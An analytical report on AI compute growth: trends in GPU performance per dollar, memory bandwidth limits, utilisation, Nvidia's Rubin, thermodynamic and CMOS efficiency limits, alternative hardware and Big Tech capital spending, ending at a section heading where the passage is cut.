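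To measure the trend more carefully, they collected data on 102 Nvidia datacentre GPUs released between 2007 and 2025 and fitted exponential curves. Performance in 16-bit arithmetic grew by 62% a year, doubling every 1.43 years. Even this figure includes one change of format, because Nvidia's chips had no 16-bit hardware before 2016, so the researchers used 32-bit speeds for the earlier chips.

Huang's law describes past progress reasonably well for a developer who moved from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers. It is a poor guide to the future because Nvidia has already halved the number of bits three times, from 32 to 4, and could halve it only twice more before reaching a single bit.

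### How much performance a dollar buys

Forecasts of AI depend more on price than on the speed of one chip, since developers can buy more chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the launch price of Nvidia's datacentre GPUs rose by an average of 15% a year, and the launch price of each year's fastest model rose by 23% a year.

In *Trends in AI*, a web page updated in November 2026, Epoch AI estimates that the performance of AI chips per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. An earlier version of the page gave 37%. The new estimate covers 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. For each quarter, Epoch AI adds up the performance of all the chips sold and divides it by what buyers paid, in 2025 dollars, so chips that sell in larger numbers count for more.

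Epoch AI accounts for number formats by multiplying a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so doubling the speed by halving the bits doesn't raise the score. For example, a chip that does 1,000 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 2,000 trillion at 8 bits scores 16,000 trillion in both formats.

This scoring method works only if halving the number of bits doubles the speed. On the B300 and its close relative the GB300, 4-bit arithmetic is about three times as fast as 8-bit arithmetic instead of twice as fast, because Nvidia added extra 4-bit capacity. The GB300 has the same 8-bit speed as the earlier GB200, but Epoch AI rates it a third better value for money, so its score must be based on the 4-bit figure. By the end of 2025, the GB300 accounted for more than half of the spending in the sample.

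The effect on the trend is large. Performance per dollar rose about 2.5-fold between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, or 40% a year. The fitted curve gives 49% a year because several quarters in between were low. Scoring the GB300 on its 8-bit speed reduces the rise to about 2.1-fold, or roughly 30% a year. Epoch AI's method removes most, but not all, of the distortion from shorter formats.

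The choice of dates also matters, because the gains come in jumps. A given chip's speed stays the same and its price falls only slightly, so average performance per dollar rises mainly when buyers switch to the next generation. In the third quarter of 2024, 71% of spending in the sample went to Nvidia's H100 and its close relative the H200. A year later, 72% went to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Performance per dollar had grown by only 6% a year until mid-2024, which would have suggested that progress had nearly stopped, and then it roughly doubled in a year. For the whole trend, Epoch AI gives a range of 36% to 66% a year, and its own earlier figure falls within that range.

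| Measure of growth per dollar | Chips and period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, operations × bits | 24 chips weighted by spending, 2023–2025 | 49% |
| Epoch AI, older series, 16-bit or 32-bit | About 170 devices of many kinds | 30% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 16-bit | Nvidia datacentre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 41% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 32-bit | The same | 31% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, memory speed | The same | 8% |

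Del Sozzo and colleagues think Epoch AI's older series is too low, because it gives rarely used devices as much weight as common ones and separates Tensor Cores from ordinary arithmetic. But they found prices for only about two-thirds of their own GPUs, since Nvidia rarely publishes them, and did not adjust for inflation.

Chip prices also include profit. In Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e has about 2.5 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300, mainly because Epoch AI counts what Google pays its manufacturing partners for the TPU, while the GB300's price includes Nvidia's large margin. If competition forced Nvidia to charge less, developers would get a one-time gain in computing per dollar without any technical progress.

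### Did GPUs peak in 2018?

Dettmers bases the claim that GPUs peaked in performance per dollar around 2018 on a list of one-off features: 16-bit arithmetic, Tensor Cores, high-bandwidth memory, a unit that moves data between memories, and then 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic. But half of these features came before the supposed peak, since Nvidia introduced 16-bit hardware and high-bandwidth memory in 2016 and Tensor Cores in 2017.

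Epoch AI's data also contradict the claim. Performance per dollar rose about tenfold between the P100 of 2016 and the A100 of 2020. Progress then slowed, but performance per dollar still rose a further 2.7-fold between the A100 and the GB200, which began selling in late 2024. The GB200's score is the same at 4, 8 and 16 bits, so the second gain doesn't come from shorter formats.

Dettmers is closer to the truth if we ignore every special feature, such as Tensor Cores. Without them, the V100 of 2017 did about 16 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations a second and sold for around $10,000. The H100 does 67 trillion and cost $30,000 in 2023. A dollar bought only about 40% more computing speed after six years, and less than that after inflation. But nobody trains large models without these features, so this comparison is a poor guide to the cost of AI.

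Data on energy efficiency give him better support. A presentation published by the ACM, a society for computing professionals, lists the A100 at 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second on 400 watts. Two years later, the H100 did 1.8 times as many operations per watt. The B300 came three years after the H100 and did only 1.4 times as many per watt. The best GPUs had improved by 55% a year on this measure since 2007, but the rate between the H100 and the B300 was about 13%.

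Dettmers's wider point is that a feature can be used up, and for some features this is plainly true. Only 11% of instruction overhead is left to remove. Putting more silicon in a package raises the performance of a "GPU" but also raises its cost and power. It is less clear whether number formats are used up. Dettmers's own research found that 4 bits usually gives the most accurate model for a fixed amount of memory, and he expects any further reduction to be a trade-off. Dally says that designers can go "quite a bit less than four bits", and that some coding methods use less than one bit per number on average. He admits that the next step will be harder than going from 32 bits to 16. He also has a commercial interest in selling chips, and he wouldn't say what is planned.

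A series of one-off improvements can still add up to a long exponential trend. Particle accelerators improved exponentially for half a century because engineers replaced each design as it reached its limit. So Dettmers needs to show that no new features are left to add to chips, which a list of past features doesn't do.

### Why moving data is the bottleneck

A chip runs below its peak speed when it has to wait for data. This happens most often when a language model writes its answer. The model reads the user's whole question at once, so the chip can use each of the model's numbers for many words. But the model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to read all the numbers it needs from memory again, and for a single user it uses each of them only once.

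Take a model with 100 billion numbers at 4 bits each, or 50 billion bytes, running on a B300:

1. The B300's memory delivers 8 trillion bytes a second, so reading the model takes about 6 thousandths of a second.
2. Each number takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a token needs 200 billion operations. At 14,000 trillion a second, these take about 14 millionths of a second.
3. The arithmetic units therefore work for about 0.2% of the time and wait for the rest.

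A company can fix much of this by serving many users together. The chip reads each number once and applies it to everyone's next token. In this example, keeping the arithmetic units busy would take about 440 users. But the chip must also read a separate record of each user's conversation, and every user waits longer for an answer. Shorter formats help here too, because a 4-bit model is half the size of an 8-bit one.

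Arithmetic speed has long grown faster than memory speed. In Del Sozzo and colleagues' data on the best GPU of each year, 16-bit arithmetic speed grew by 69% a year and memory speed by 30%. Across all the GPUs in the data, memory speed per dollar grew by only 8% a year, because prices also rose. The researchers add that a shortage of memory chips is now raising prices.

Moving data also takes far more energy than calculating with it. Dally's 2023 slides, which use figures for an older 45 nm process, give 3.7 trillionths of a joule for multiplying two 32-bit numbers and 640 for reading one from ordinary memory outside the chip. Hennessy's *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI* gives 1,300 to 2,600 for an access to outside memory. Within the chip, reading a number takes about 5 trillionths of a joule from a small memory next to the arithmetic unit and about 50 from a large memory spread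 over the chip. The large memory is made up of small ones, so the other 45 are used to carry signals across the chip.

These figures support Dettmers's principle that computation is physical, but they don't show that designers have run out of ways to work within physical limits. When Nvidia's researchers built an experimental chip and arranged the work so that data travelled as little as possible, arithmetic used about half of the energy, the largest share.

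Memory size can matter as much as speed. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* compared the two chips on a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The chips' memory is equally fast, but the GB300 has 1.5 times as much of it and does 4-bit arithmetic 1.5 times as fast. The GB300 produced up to 2.8 times as many tokens per GPU at the same speed per user. The model's parameters take up about 800 billion bytes, which left so little free memory on the GB200 that the software had to work around the shortage. This was the largest gap in the test, but it shows how far real performance can differ from the specifications, in this case to the newer chip's advantage.

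### How much speed goes unused

Dan Fu replied to Dettmers that developers leave much of their chips' speed unused. He puts training runs such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 at about 20% of peak speed. According to Together AI, he puts models that are answering users lower still, often below 10%. Machine Heart's *Musk's 550K Nvidia GPUs Achieve Only 11% Utilization* cites a report by the news site The Information that xAI used about 11% of the peak speed of some 550,000 GPUs, or about what 60,000 would provide at full speed.

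Utilisation in training is low partly because shorter number formats raise a chip's peak speed. When Meta trained Llama 3 with 16-bit numbers, it reported about 400 trillion operations a second on each H100, roughly 40% of the peak. For the largest Llama 4 model it switched to 8-bit numbers, which double the peak, and reported 390 trillion. Utilisation fell to 20%, although each chip did about as much work as before. Fu can argue from this example that better software could still provide half of the speed, while Dettmers can argue that the 8-bit feature added speed that Meta couldn't use.

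Meta's experience with Llama 3 suggests that 40% utilization is a realistic target. Going from 20% to 40% would double the useful computing power of existing chips, equal to 1.7 years of progress at Epoch AI's rate of 49% a year. Even perfect utilization, a fivefold gain, would equal only about four years of progress. A developer starting at 11% could gain up to 3.6-fold by reaching 40%.

Utilisation is lower when chips answer users, so the potential gain looks larger, but much of it is out of reach, as the example of the 100-billion-number model shows. When the chip is waiting for memory, software can only put the idle arithmetic units to work by grouping more users together, shrinking the model or making the chip read less data.

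Software improves quickly when engineers work on it. Dally says that Nvidia made the H100 2.5 to 3 times as fast on standard tests within six months of its first results, without changing the hardware. The first results came from almost untuned software, so later gains are likely to be smaller. In his debate with Dettmers on The MAD Podcast, Fu said that AI agents had become good enough to help write low-level GPU programs, which is among the hardest work in the field. If so, developers may get the remaining speed out of existing chips sooner, but the total available stays the same.

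### The chips of 2026

Dettmers wrote in December 2025 that the last generation of significant GPU improvements had essentially already come. He expected improvements to whole racks of chips to run out in 2026 or 2027. Nvidia's Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, is the first test of both predictions.

Nvidia rates a Rubin GPU at 35,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second for training, 2.5 times the B300's speed. It also quotes 50,000 trillion for answering users, but that figure relies on compressing data inside the chip. At 8 bits, Rubin is between three and four times as fast as the B300. Both have two full-size pieces of silicon, so the gain doesn't come from a larger chip. Press reports put Rubin's power at 1,800 to 2,300 watts, which would make it roughly twice as efficient as the B300 at 8 bits.

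Its memory bandwidth has grown almost as much, from 8 to 22 trillion bytes a second. AMD announced a similar jump for its MI455X, from 8 to 19.6 trillion. Both companies use a new generation of high-bandwidth memory with twice as many data connections per stack. Nvidia also doubled the speed of the links between GPUs.

These are manufacturers' ratings, and the price of a Rubin GPU isn't public, so outsiders can't yet calculate the gain per dollar. Epoch AI's series ends in 2025, before Rubin went on sale. But a chip that does three times the 8-bit arithmetic with the same area of silicon, and reads memory almost three times as fast, is a significant improvement, so Dettmers was wrong on this point within a year.

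He may still be right about the longer run. Rubin has about 1.6 times as many transistors as Blackwell, thanks to a newer manufacturing process, but the extra transistors can't by themselves explain a threefold gain. Much of the rest must come from giving more of the chip to short number formats, which Nvidia can do only until it runs out of space to convert. Dally thinks there is "still room for a bunch of doublings", though he too expects less and less from manufacturing. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the past rates will continue, because shorter formats and multi-chip packages are short-term solutions.

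Judging by Dally's factors, progress could slow to about 10% a year if number formats, instructions, skipped zeros and extra silicon all stopped contributing. Only the manufacturing process would be left, and it made chips three times as good in twelve years.

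## The physical limits of computation

Physics sets a minimum on the energy a computation uses, and today's chips use millions of times more. Engineers can't close most of that gap with the kind of chip they build now, but by the most careful estimate, such chips could still become roughly 300 times as efficient as the hardware of 2026. At the historical rate, that improvement would take about 17 years.

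### Landauer's principle

In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer argued that a computer must release heat whenever it destroys information. Suppose that a memory cell holds either a 0 or a 1, and the computer resets it to 0. Two possible states become one, which lowers the cell's entropy (its disorder) by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't let total entropy fall, so the surroundings must gain at least that much. Heat Q flowing into surroundings at temperature T adds Q/T of entropy, so:

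Q ≥ kT ln 2

Erasing one bit at room temperature (300 kelvin) takes at least 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Ordinary logic gates erase information constantly. An AND gate, for example, turns two bits into one, and an output of 0 could have come from any of three input combinations.

Physicists first measured this heat in 2012, and in 2016 another team flipped a magnetic bit using only 44% more energy than the minimum. A few philosophers of physics still dispute Landauer's derivation, but most physicists accept it. Cooling the chip lowers T but doesn't lower the total energy needed, because even a perfect refrigerator uses enough energy pumping the heat into the room to bring the total back to kT ln 2 at room temperature.

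Nvidia says that a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 of its Rubin GPUs can perform 1.4 × 10²¹ 4-bit operations a second in training. That is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per operation, or 25 million times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit.

### Why the gap looks larger than it is

One FLOP involves many bits. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) count about 300 transistors in a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers. They estimate that a FLOP switches as few as 30 transistors if most of the circuit stays idle, and as many as 3,000 if it needs a lot of control circuitry. At 300 switches per FLOP, each switch on a Rubin chip uses about 80,000 times Landauer's minimum.

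Chips also have to be reliable. Heat jostles electrons, and the chance that it pushes a bit over an energy barrier E is roughly e^(−E/kT). With a barrier of only kT ln 2, that chance is one half, so the bit is useless. A chip with 100 billion transistors running at 2 gigahertz has about 6 × 10²⁷ chances a year for a heat-induced error. Keeping errors to one a year requires a barrier of about 64 kT, about 90 times Landauer's minimum. That reduces the gap from a factor of 80,000 to about 900.

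Computing faster also takes more energy. *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (2026) explains that a computer could reach Landauer's limit only by staying in equilibrium throughout, so any computation that finishes in a finite time uses more energy than that minimum.

Moving data also takes far more energy than arithmetic, and newer manufacturing processes haven't changed that. On a 7 nm process, fetching a 16-bit number from high-bandwidth memory takes about 400 times as much energy as multiplying it, according to figures in *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* (Lemieux and Overton, 2026).

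Some comparisons with Landauer's limit don't account for this. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) estimates that AI hardware is 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit, but it attributes much of that gap to the trillion or so FLOP that a model needs to produce one token, and better chips can't reduce that number.

### The limit for conventional chips

Ho and colleagues tried to estimate how efficient conventional chips could become. They mean digital chips that store information as electric charge, keep memory separate from logic, and lose nearly all the energy of each switch as heat. They add two costs, one for switching transistors and one for charging the wires between them:

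energy per FLOP = (Q × N) + (C × L × N × V²)

Q is the energy per switch and N the number of transistors switched. C is the wire's capacitance per unit of length, L is the length of wire per switched transistor, and V is the supply voltage. The researchers gave each quantity a range:

| Quantity | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch (Q) | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules | Landauer's minimum plus a margin for reliability |
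| Transistors switched (N) | 30 to 3,000 | A 4-bit multiplier, with more or less control circuitry |
| Wire capacitance (C) | 0.2 to 2 picofarads per cm | Today's value is 2 and has hardly changed in 15 years |
| Wire length (L) | 12.5 to 190 nm | About 240 nm on Nvidia's H100 |
| Supply voltage (V) | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | About 0.7 today |

If each quantity is set to the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, transistors and wires each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per FLOP, which would allow roughly 9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule. Ho and colleagues instead repeatedly drew random values from all the ranges and got an average of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule. The average is lower because the larger of the two energy uses in each draw dominates the total. The standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction.

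To compare this with the H100, which has no 4-bit arithmetic, they assumed that a 16-bit operation takes 16 times the energy of a 4-bit one. They concluded that progress had a 50% chance of ending after a further 207-fold gain.

The H100 went on sale in 2022, so the remaining factor needs updating. Nvidia lists Rubin at 4,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* gives an unofficial power rating of 2,300 watts. At that power, the remaining factor is about 170 at 16 bits, so four years of progress have used up little of the room for improvement. At 4 bits, the factor is about 310, with a range of roughly 60 to 1,500. The factors differ because Rubin's 4-bit arithmetic is only about nine times as fast as its 16-bit arithmetic, rather than 16 times. At Nvidia's original figure of 1,800 watts,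 they would be about 130 and 240.

These figures are optimistic in one important way, because the model counts only the short wires inside the arithmetic units and leaves out moving data to and from memory. According to *RPU* (2026), a proposal for a new AI chip, HBM3e high-bandwidth memory uses 3.44 trillionths of a joule per bit. Reading a 4-bit number from it takes as much energy as about 200 operations on Rubin. If arithmetic reached the estimated limit and memory didn't improve, one read would take as much energy as about 65,000 operations, so Dettmers's point about data movement gets stronger as chips approach the limit. *RPU* proposes memory that would use less than half as much energy per bit, but with far less capacity and at a higher price per byte.

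### How far could AI progress in total?

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, looked beyond conventional chips. His estimate, in Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), covers three ways to increase effective compute:

- Better software could multiply it by about 10¹². Davidson puts a human lifetime's learning at 10²⁴ FLOP, and projected that GPT-6 would need 10²⁹. If the computations are equally useful, a model that learned as efficiently as a person would need 100,000 times less compute. He thinks better data and algorithms than the brain's could add a factor of 10⁴ to 10¹⁰.
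- Better chips could multiply it by about 200 within current technology, which is Ho and colleagues' result, and by about a million if technology approached Landauer's limit.
- More chips could multiply it by about 10⁵ using solar power on Earth, and by a further 10⁹ using all the energy the Sun emits.

Excluding energy from space, these factors multiply to 10²³. Davidson presents the estimate as a rough research note and says progress could slow long before it reaches any of these limits.

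The software figure is the largest and the least certain, since it depends on comparing a brain's computations with a model's. The million-fold gain from chips is also too high for ordinary logic. Davidson assumes ten bit erasures per FLOP, each at Landauer's minimum energy, which gives 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. Even the most favourable values in Ho and colleagues' ranges allow only about 10¹⁸ FLOP per joule, counting just the transistors' energy use, because transistors need more than the minimum energy to switch reliably. Reaching Davidson's figure would probably require a different kind of computer.

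### What the brain shows

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, less than a hundredth of the power of one Rubin GPU. Physics therefore permits human-level intelligence on very little power. The brain's efficiency per operation is harder to estimate, because there is no agreed definition of an operation in the brain.

The online essay *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* estimates that the brain's synapses, the connections between neurons, handle about 10¹⁴ signals a second. It suggests that a GPU might need 10¹⁶ FLOP/s to match this, because neurons skip inactive connections while a GPU usually includes them in its calculations. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026) uses 10¹⁸ operations a second for the brain. Davidson's figure for the computation in a lifetime's learning implies about 10¹⁵.

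| Estimate | Operations per second | Operations per joule, at 20 watts | Compared with Rubin at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, signals | 10¹⁴ | 5 × 10¹² | A third as efficient |
| Implied by Forethought | 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹³ | 3 times |
| *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, GPU equivalent | 10¹⁶ | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 30 times |
| *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* | 10¹⁸ | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 3,000 times |

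This range is so wide that the brain could be less efficient than a current chip or ten times more efficient than the estimated limit for conventional chips.

The essay replies to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about AI, who claims that the brain is about half a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows. By the essay's calculation, a brain a million times as efficient as ours would have only about one electronvolt for each synaptic signal. That is 56 times Landauer's minimum, but less than one reliable transistor switch needs by the estimate above. The essay concludes that only a reversible computer, which avoids erasing information, could be that efficient.

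The brain's existence also doesn't establish what people can manufacture. The brain grows from cells, forms its wiring in three dimensions, and stores memory in the same synapses that do the computing. It is also slow, with neurons performing only about 100 sequential steps per second. The essay argues that machines built from similar parts would trade speed for energy efficiency and take years or decades to train.

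But AI developers don't have to match the brain's efficiency. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, powering a 2,300-watt chip costs 23 cents an hour. If one of these chips could do a skilled person's work, its electricity would cost far less than the person's wages.

### Other kinds of computer

Reversible computers keep enough information to run each step backwards, so Landauer's minimum doesn't apply to them. The practical version, adiabatic logic, charges its circuits slowly and then recovers the charge. Charging a capacitance C through a resistance R over a time t wastes about (RC/t) × CV², as long as t is much longer than RC, so taking ten times as long wastes a tenth as much energy. *RENESIS* (2026), which describes software for designing such circuits, confirms that the energy they waste falls roughly in proportion to their speed. The circuits also need extra wires and extra steps to undo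 intermediate results. According to *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026), converting an ordinary design would probably make the chip larger. The start-up Vaire Computing reported in 2025 that a test chip had recovered part of its energy, but the chip is far from being a processor that can run an AI model.

Cost is a bigger obstacle to reversible computing for now. Ho and colleagues calculate that a $30,000 H100 uses about $3,000 of electricity over five years. Running chips at a tenth of the speed would save at most $2,700 of that, but a developer would need nine more chips to do the same work. Reversible computing makes economic sense only if chips become very cheap compared with electricity.

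Analogue chips store each of a model's numbers as an electrical conductance. Applying a voltage produces a current equal to the voltage times the conductance, and currents that meet on a wire add up, so the memory does the multiplying and adding. This avoids most data movement, but noise limits precision, and converting signals to and from digital form takes energy. In 2023 IBM reported 12.4 trillion operations per joule from an analogue chip that transcribed speech. That was very efficient at the time, but Nvidia's Rubin, a digital chip, now reaches about 15 trillion at 4 bits.

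The predicted energy savings are much larger for analogue hardware. *Training thermodynamic computers by gradient descent* (2025) studies machines that compute with random thermal motion, and estimates that one could recognize a handwritten digit using less than a ten-millionth of the energy a digital chip needs. Nobody has built this hardware, and the estimate concerns a network with only 26,432 multiplications.

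Optical chips multiply by passing light through adjustable components. Lightmatter, an American company, reported in 2025 that its optical processor ran standard image and language models at 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second on about 80 watts. That is 0.8 trillion operations per joule, around half of what Rubin achieves at 16 bits. Light beams barely affect each other, so electronics still have to store the data and do the other steps. Light is better suited to carrying data between chips, and companies already use it for that.

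Superconducting circuits have no electrical resistance, but they need cooling to about 4 kelvin. Even a perfect refrigerator uses 74 joules to remove one joule of heat at that temperature, and real ones use several times more. Researchers at Yokohama National University built a 4-bit superconducting processor with about 20,000 switching elements. They estimated that the technology could be about 80 times as energy-efficient as conventional chips, including the cooling. Nvidia's Rubin chip has 336 billion transistors, so superconducting processors would need far more switching elements before they could compete.

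The analogue and optical results show that these machines can run real AI models, but not that they can do it more efficiently than the best GPUs. No leading developer is known to have trained a large model on any of these technologies.

### Why quantum computers don't replace AI chips

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. A group of n qubits can represent 2ⁿ possibilities at once, but measuring them yields only one. The computer is useful when an algorithm makes the wrong answers cancel out, and researchers know how to do that for only some problems, such as factoring large numbers and simulating molecules.

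AI models mostly multiply huge grids of numbers. A quantum computer would first have to load those numbers, which can take as long as the multiplication it was meant to speed up. It could then read out only a little of the result at a time. Qubits also make so many errors that each reliable qubit may require hundreds or thousands of physical qubits.

For general searches, the best possible quantum algorithm needs about √N steps to search N possibilities. If each reliable quantum step takes ten microseconds and a GPU checks 10¹⁶ possibilities a second, the quantum computer is faster only when there are more than about 10²² possibilities. A search of that size would take either machine about 12 days.

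*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026) argues that quantum computing is "thermally futile" on Earth because pumping heat out of hardware at 0.015 kelvin takes so much energy. Even an ideal refrigerator would use 20,000 joules for each joule removed. But quantum processors release very little heat at that temperature, so the energy needed to remove it isn't the main problem. They may help AI indirectly, for example by simulating materials for better chips.

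### How many years of growth are left

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives the long-run rate of improvement. Recent progress has been slower for a fixed number format. 8-bit operations per joule grew by about 28% a year from the H100 to Rubin, and by 13% a year from the H100 to the B300. The table shows how long efficiency could keep growing at each rate, starting from Rubin's 4-bit efficiency, before it reaches various limits.

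| Yearly gain | 60-fold (low estimate) | 300-fold (central) | 1,500-fold (high) | 2-million-fold (Davidson's limit for chips) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 12 years | 17 years | 22 years | 43 years |
| 28% | 17 years | 23 years | 30 years | 59 years |
| 13% | 34 years | 47 years | 60 years | 119 years |

Progress would probably slow as chips neared the limit, so it could fall below the trend earlier than these figures suggest. Chips could also stop getting cheaper long before they stop getting more efficient.

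The energy limit is too far away to matter much for a forecast that extends to 2030 or 2035. It doesn't support Dettmers's prediction that scaling would become physically infeasible within one or two years. But a forecast that assumes 40% growth until 2060 requires either that conventional chips pass even the high estimate of their limit or that another technology replace them.

The limit applies to computing per joule, so developers can still increase total computing by using more electricity. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour and full utilization, the electricity for the 10²⁹ FLOP that Davidson projected for GPT-6 would cost about $185 million on Rubin chips at 4-bit precision and about $600,000 on chips operating at the central estimate of the limit.

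## Growth in total computing power: money, factories and electricity

Physical limits are still far off, so developers can get more computing power by buying more chips. Higher spending accounts for about three-quarters of the recent growth in training compute, and better chips for about a quarter. Spending can't keep rising at the same rate for many more years, but it was still rising fast in late 2026.

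### How much of the growth came from spending

In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the training compute of the largest language models had grown 5-fold a year since 2020. It put the growth in training costs at 3.5-fold a year and the growth in chip performance per dollar at 1.49-fold. A developer who spends 3.5 times as much, and gets 1.49 times as much from each dollar, has this much more compute:

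3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2

Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so they show how much each factor contributes:

log 3.5 + log 1.49 = 0.54 + 0.17 ≈ 0.72

Better chips supply 0.17 of the 0.72, or 24%.

| What happens next | Growth in training compute per year | Time for a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Both trends continue | 5.2-fold | 1.4 years |
| Chips stop improving | 3.5-fold | 1.8 years |
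| Spending stops growing | 1.49-fold | 5.8 years |

Each tenfold increase in computing power would take about five months longer if chips stopped improving, and more than four years longer if spending stopped growing.

The three growth rates cover different periods and samples. The rate for training compute covers the largest models since 2020, and Epoch AI gives it a range of 4-fold to 6-fold. The rate for performance per dollar covers all AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025. It ranges from 36% to 66% a year, so the share from better chips could be between 20% and 29%. Developers have also trained their models for longer, which counts as spending here because it costs more.

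Epoch AI's chip sales data allow a check within a single sample, because they give both spending and performance per dollar for each quarter. Multiplying the two gives the computing power sold.

| Period | Spending on chips | Performance per dollar | Computing power sold | Share from better chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 to Q4 2023 | 4.1 times | 0.98 times | 4.0 times | None |
| Q4 2023 to Q4 2024 | 2.5 times | 1.4 times | 3.6 times | 29% |
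| Q4 2024 to Q4 2025 | 1.6 times | 1.8 times | 2.8 times | 57% |
| Whole period | 16 times | 2.5 times | 40 times | 25% |

Over the whole period, the share of growth from better chips is again a quarter. But it rose to more than half in 2025, as spending grew more slowly and buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Scoring the GB300 on its 8-bit speed lowers the 2025 figure to 47%, still about twice the long-run share. Dettmers's worry about chips therefore matters more now than it did in 2023, when nearly all the growth came from higher spending.

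This growth began before large language models. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that training compute for notable AI models had grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, mainly because developers built larger machines. By 2025 the largest had more than 100,000 chips and used as much power as a medium-sized city.

Training compute has also grown faster than the supply of chips. The total computing power of Nvidia's chips has grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019, according to Epoch AI, so the largest training runs have used a rising share of it. That share still has some room to grow. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s. At the 400 trillion operations a second that Meta got from each H100, those chips could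 perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, about 100 times what Grok 4 took.

If the largest training runs grow 5-fold a year and the supply of chips grows 2.5-fold, the share of the supply used by the largest run doubles every year. That share would rise from 1% to 10% in a little over three years. Several companies share the world's chips and need many of them to serve customers, so one training run is unlikely to get far beyond 10%. After that, training compute could grow only as fast as the supply.

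### What the companies spend

Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, do most of the buying. Their capital expenditure, or spending on buildings and equipment, passed $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculates that their plans for the full year total between $720 billion and $740 billion. In January, those plans totaled about $640 billion.

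The four spent 84% as much in the third quarter alone as in all of 2024. Their 2024 total was therefore about $250 billion, so spending has grown about 1.7-fold a year since then. With chips improving 1.49-fold a year, computing power should grow about 2.5-fold a year, which matches Epoch AI's figure for the growth in chip sales since 2024. The match is partly luck, since much of the money is spent on buildings, power equipment and networks.

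Spending at this level takes up a large part of revenue. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the third quarter, 49% of its $92.3 billion revenue, according to Ynet, an Israeli news site. Alphabet spent a little over $50 billion, roughly 40% of its revenue of about $127.5 billion. Some reports make the burden look heavier than it is. For example, IT-Online's *Big Tech debt-driven AI race tests investor confindence* (2026) compares three months of Alphabet's revenue with nine months of its capital expenditure.

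Investment in AI data centres, hardware and networks reached 1.4% of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026, twice its earlier share, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Investment in the broader category of software and information processing was 5.35% of GDP in September, compared with 4.46% at the peak of the dot-com boom in December 2000, according to figures from the broker Jefferies reported in NDTV Profit's *AI Spending Boom Nears Peak*.

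Growth in investment has to slow, because it would otherwise soon take up a large share of GDP. If investment kept growing 1.7-fold a year while the economy stayed the same size, it would rise from 1.4% of GDP to 4% in two years, 12% in four and 20% in five. At 3.5-fold a year, the growth rate of training costs, it would pass half of GDP within three years. Training budgets can grow faster than total investment only by taking a larger share of it.

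Forecasters expect growth to continue in 2027, though most expect it to be slower.

| Forecaster | What the forecast covers | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Moody's | The four companies, Oracle and CoreWeave | More than $1 trillion, up from about $800 billion |
| Estimate cited by Jefferies | The four companies | More than $1.04 trillion |
| Bank of America | The largest data-centre operators | Up to $1.163 trillion |
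| JPMorgan | All AI capital expenditure | $1.4 trillion, nearly double 2026 |

The estimate for the four companies implies growth of about 1.4-fold, down from 1.7-fold. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Moody's* (2026) reports that JPMorgan is more optimistic about 2027 but expects spending to level off in 2028. The Moody's total leaves out SpaceX, which owns the Colossus data centres in Tennessee. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* says SpaceX plans to increase its investment from $88.1 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in 2027. This plan deserves more doubt than the other forecasts because it requires a single company to triple its spending.

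### Where the money comes from

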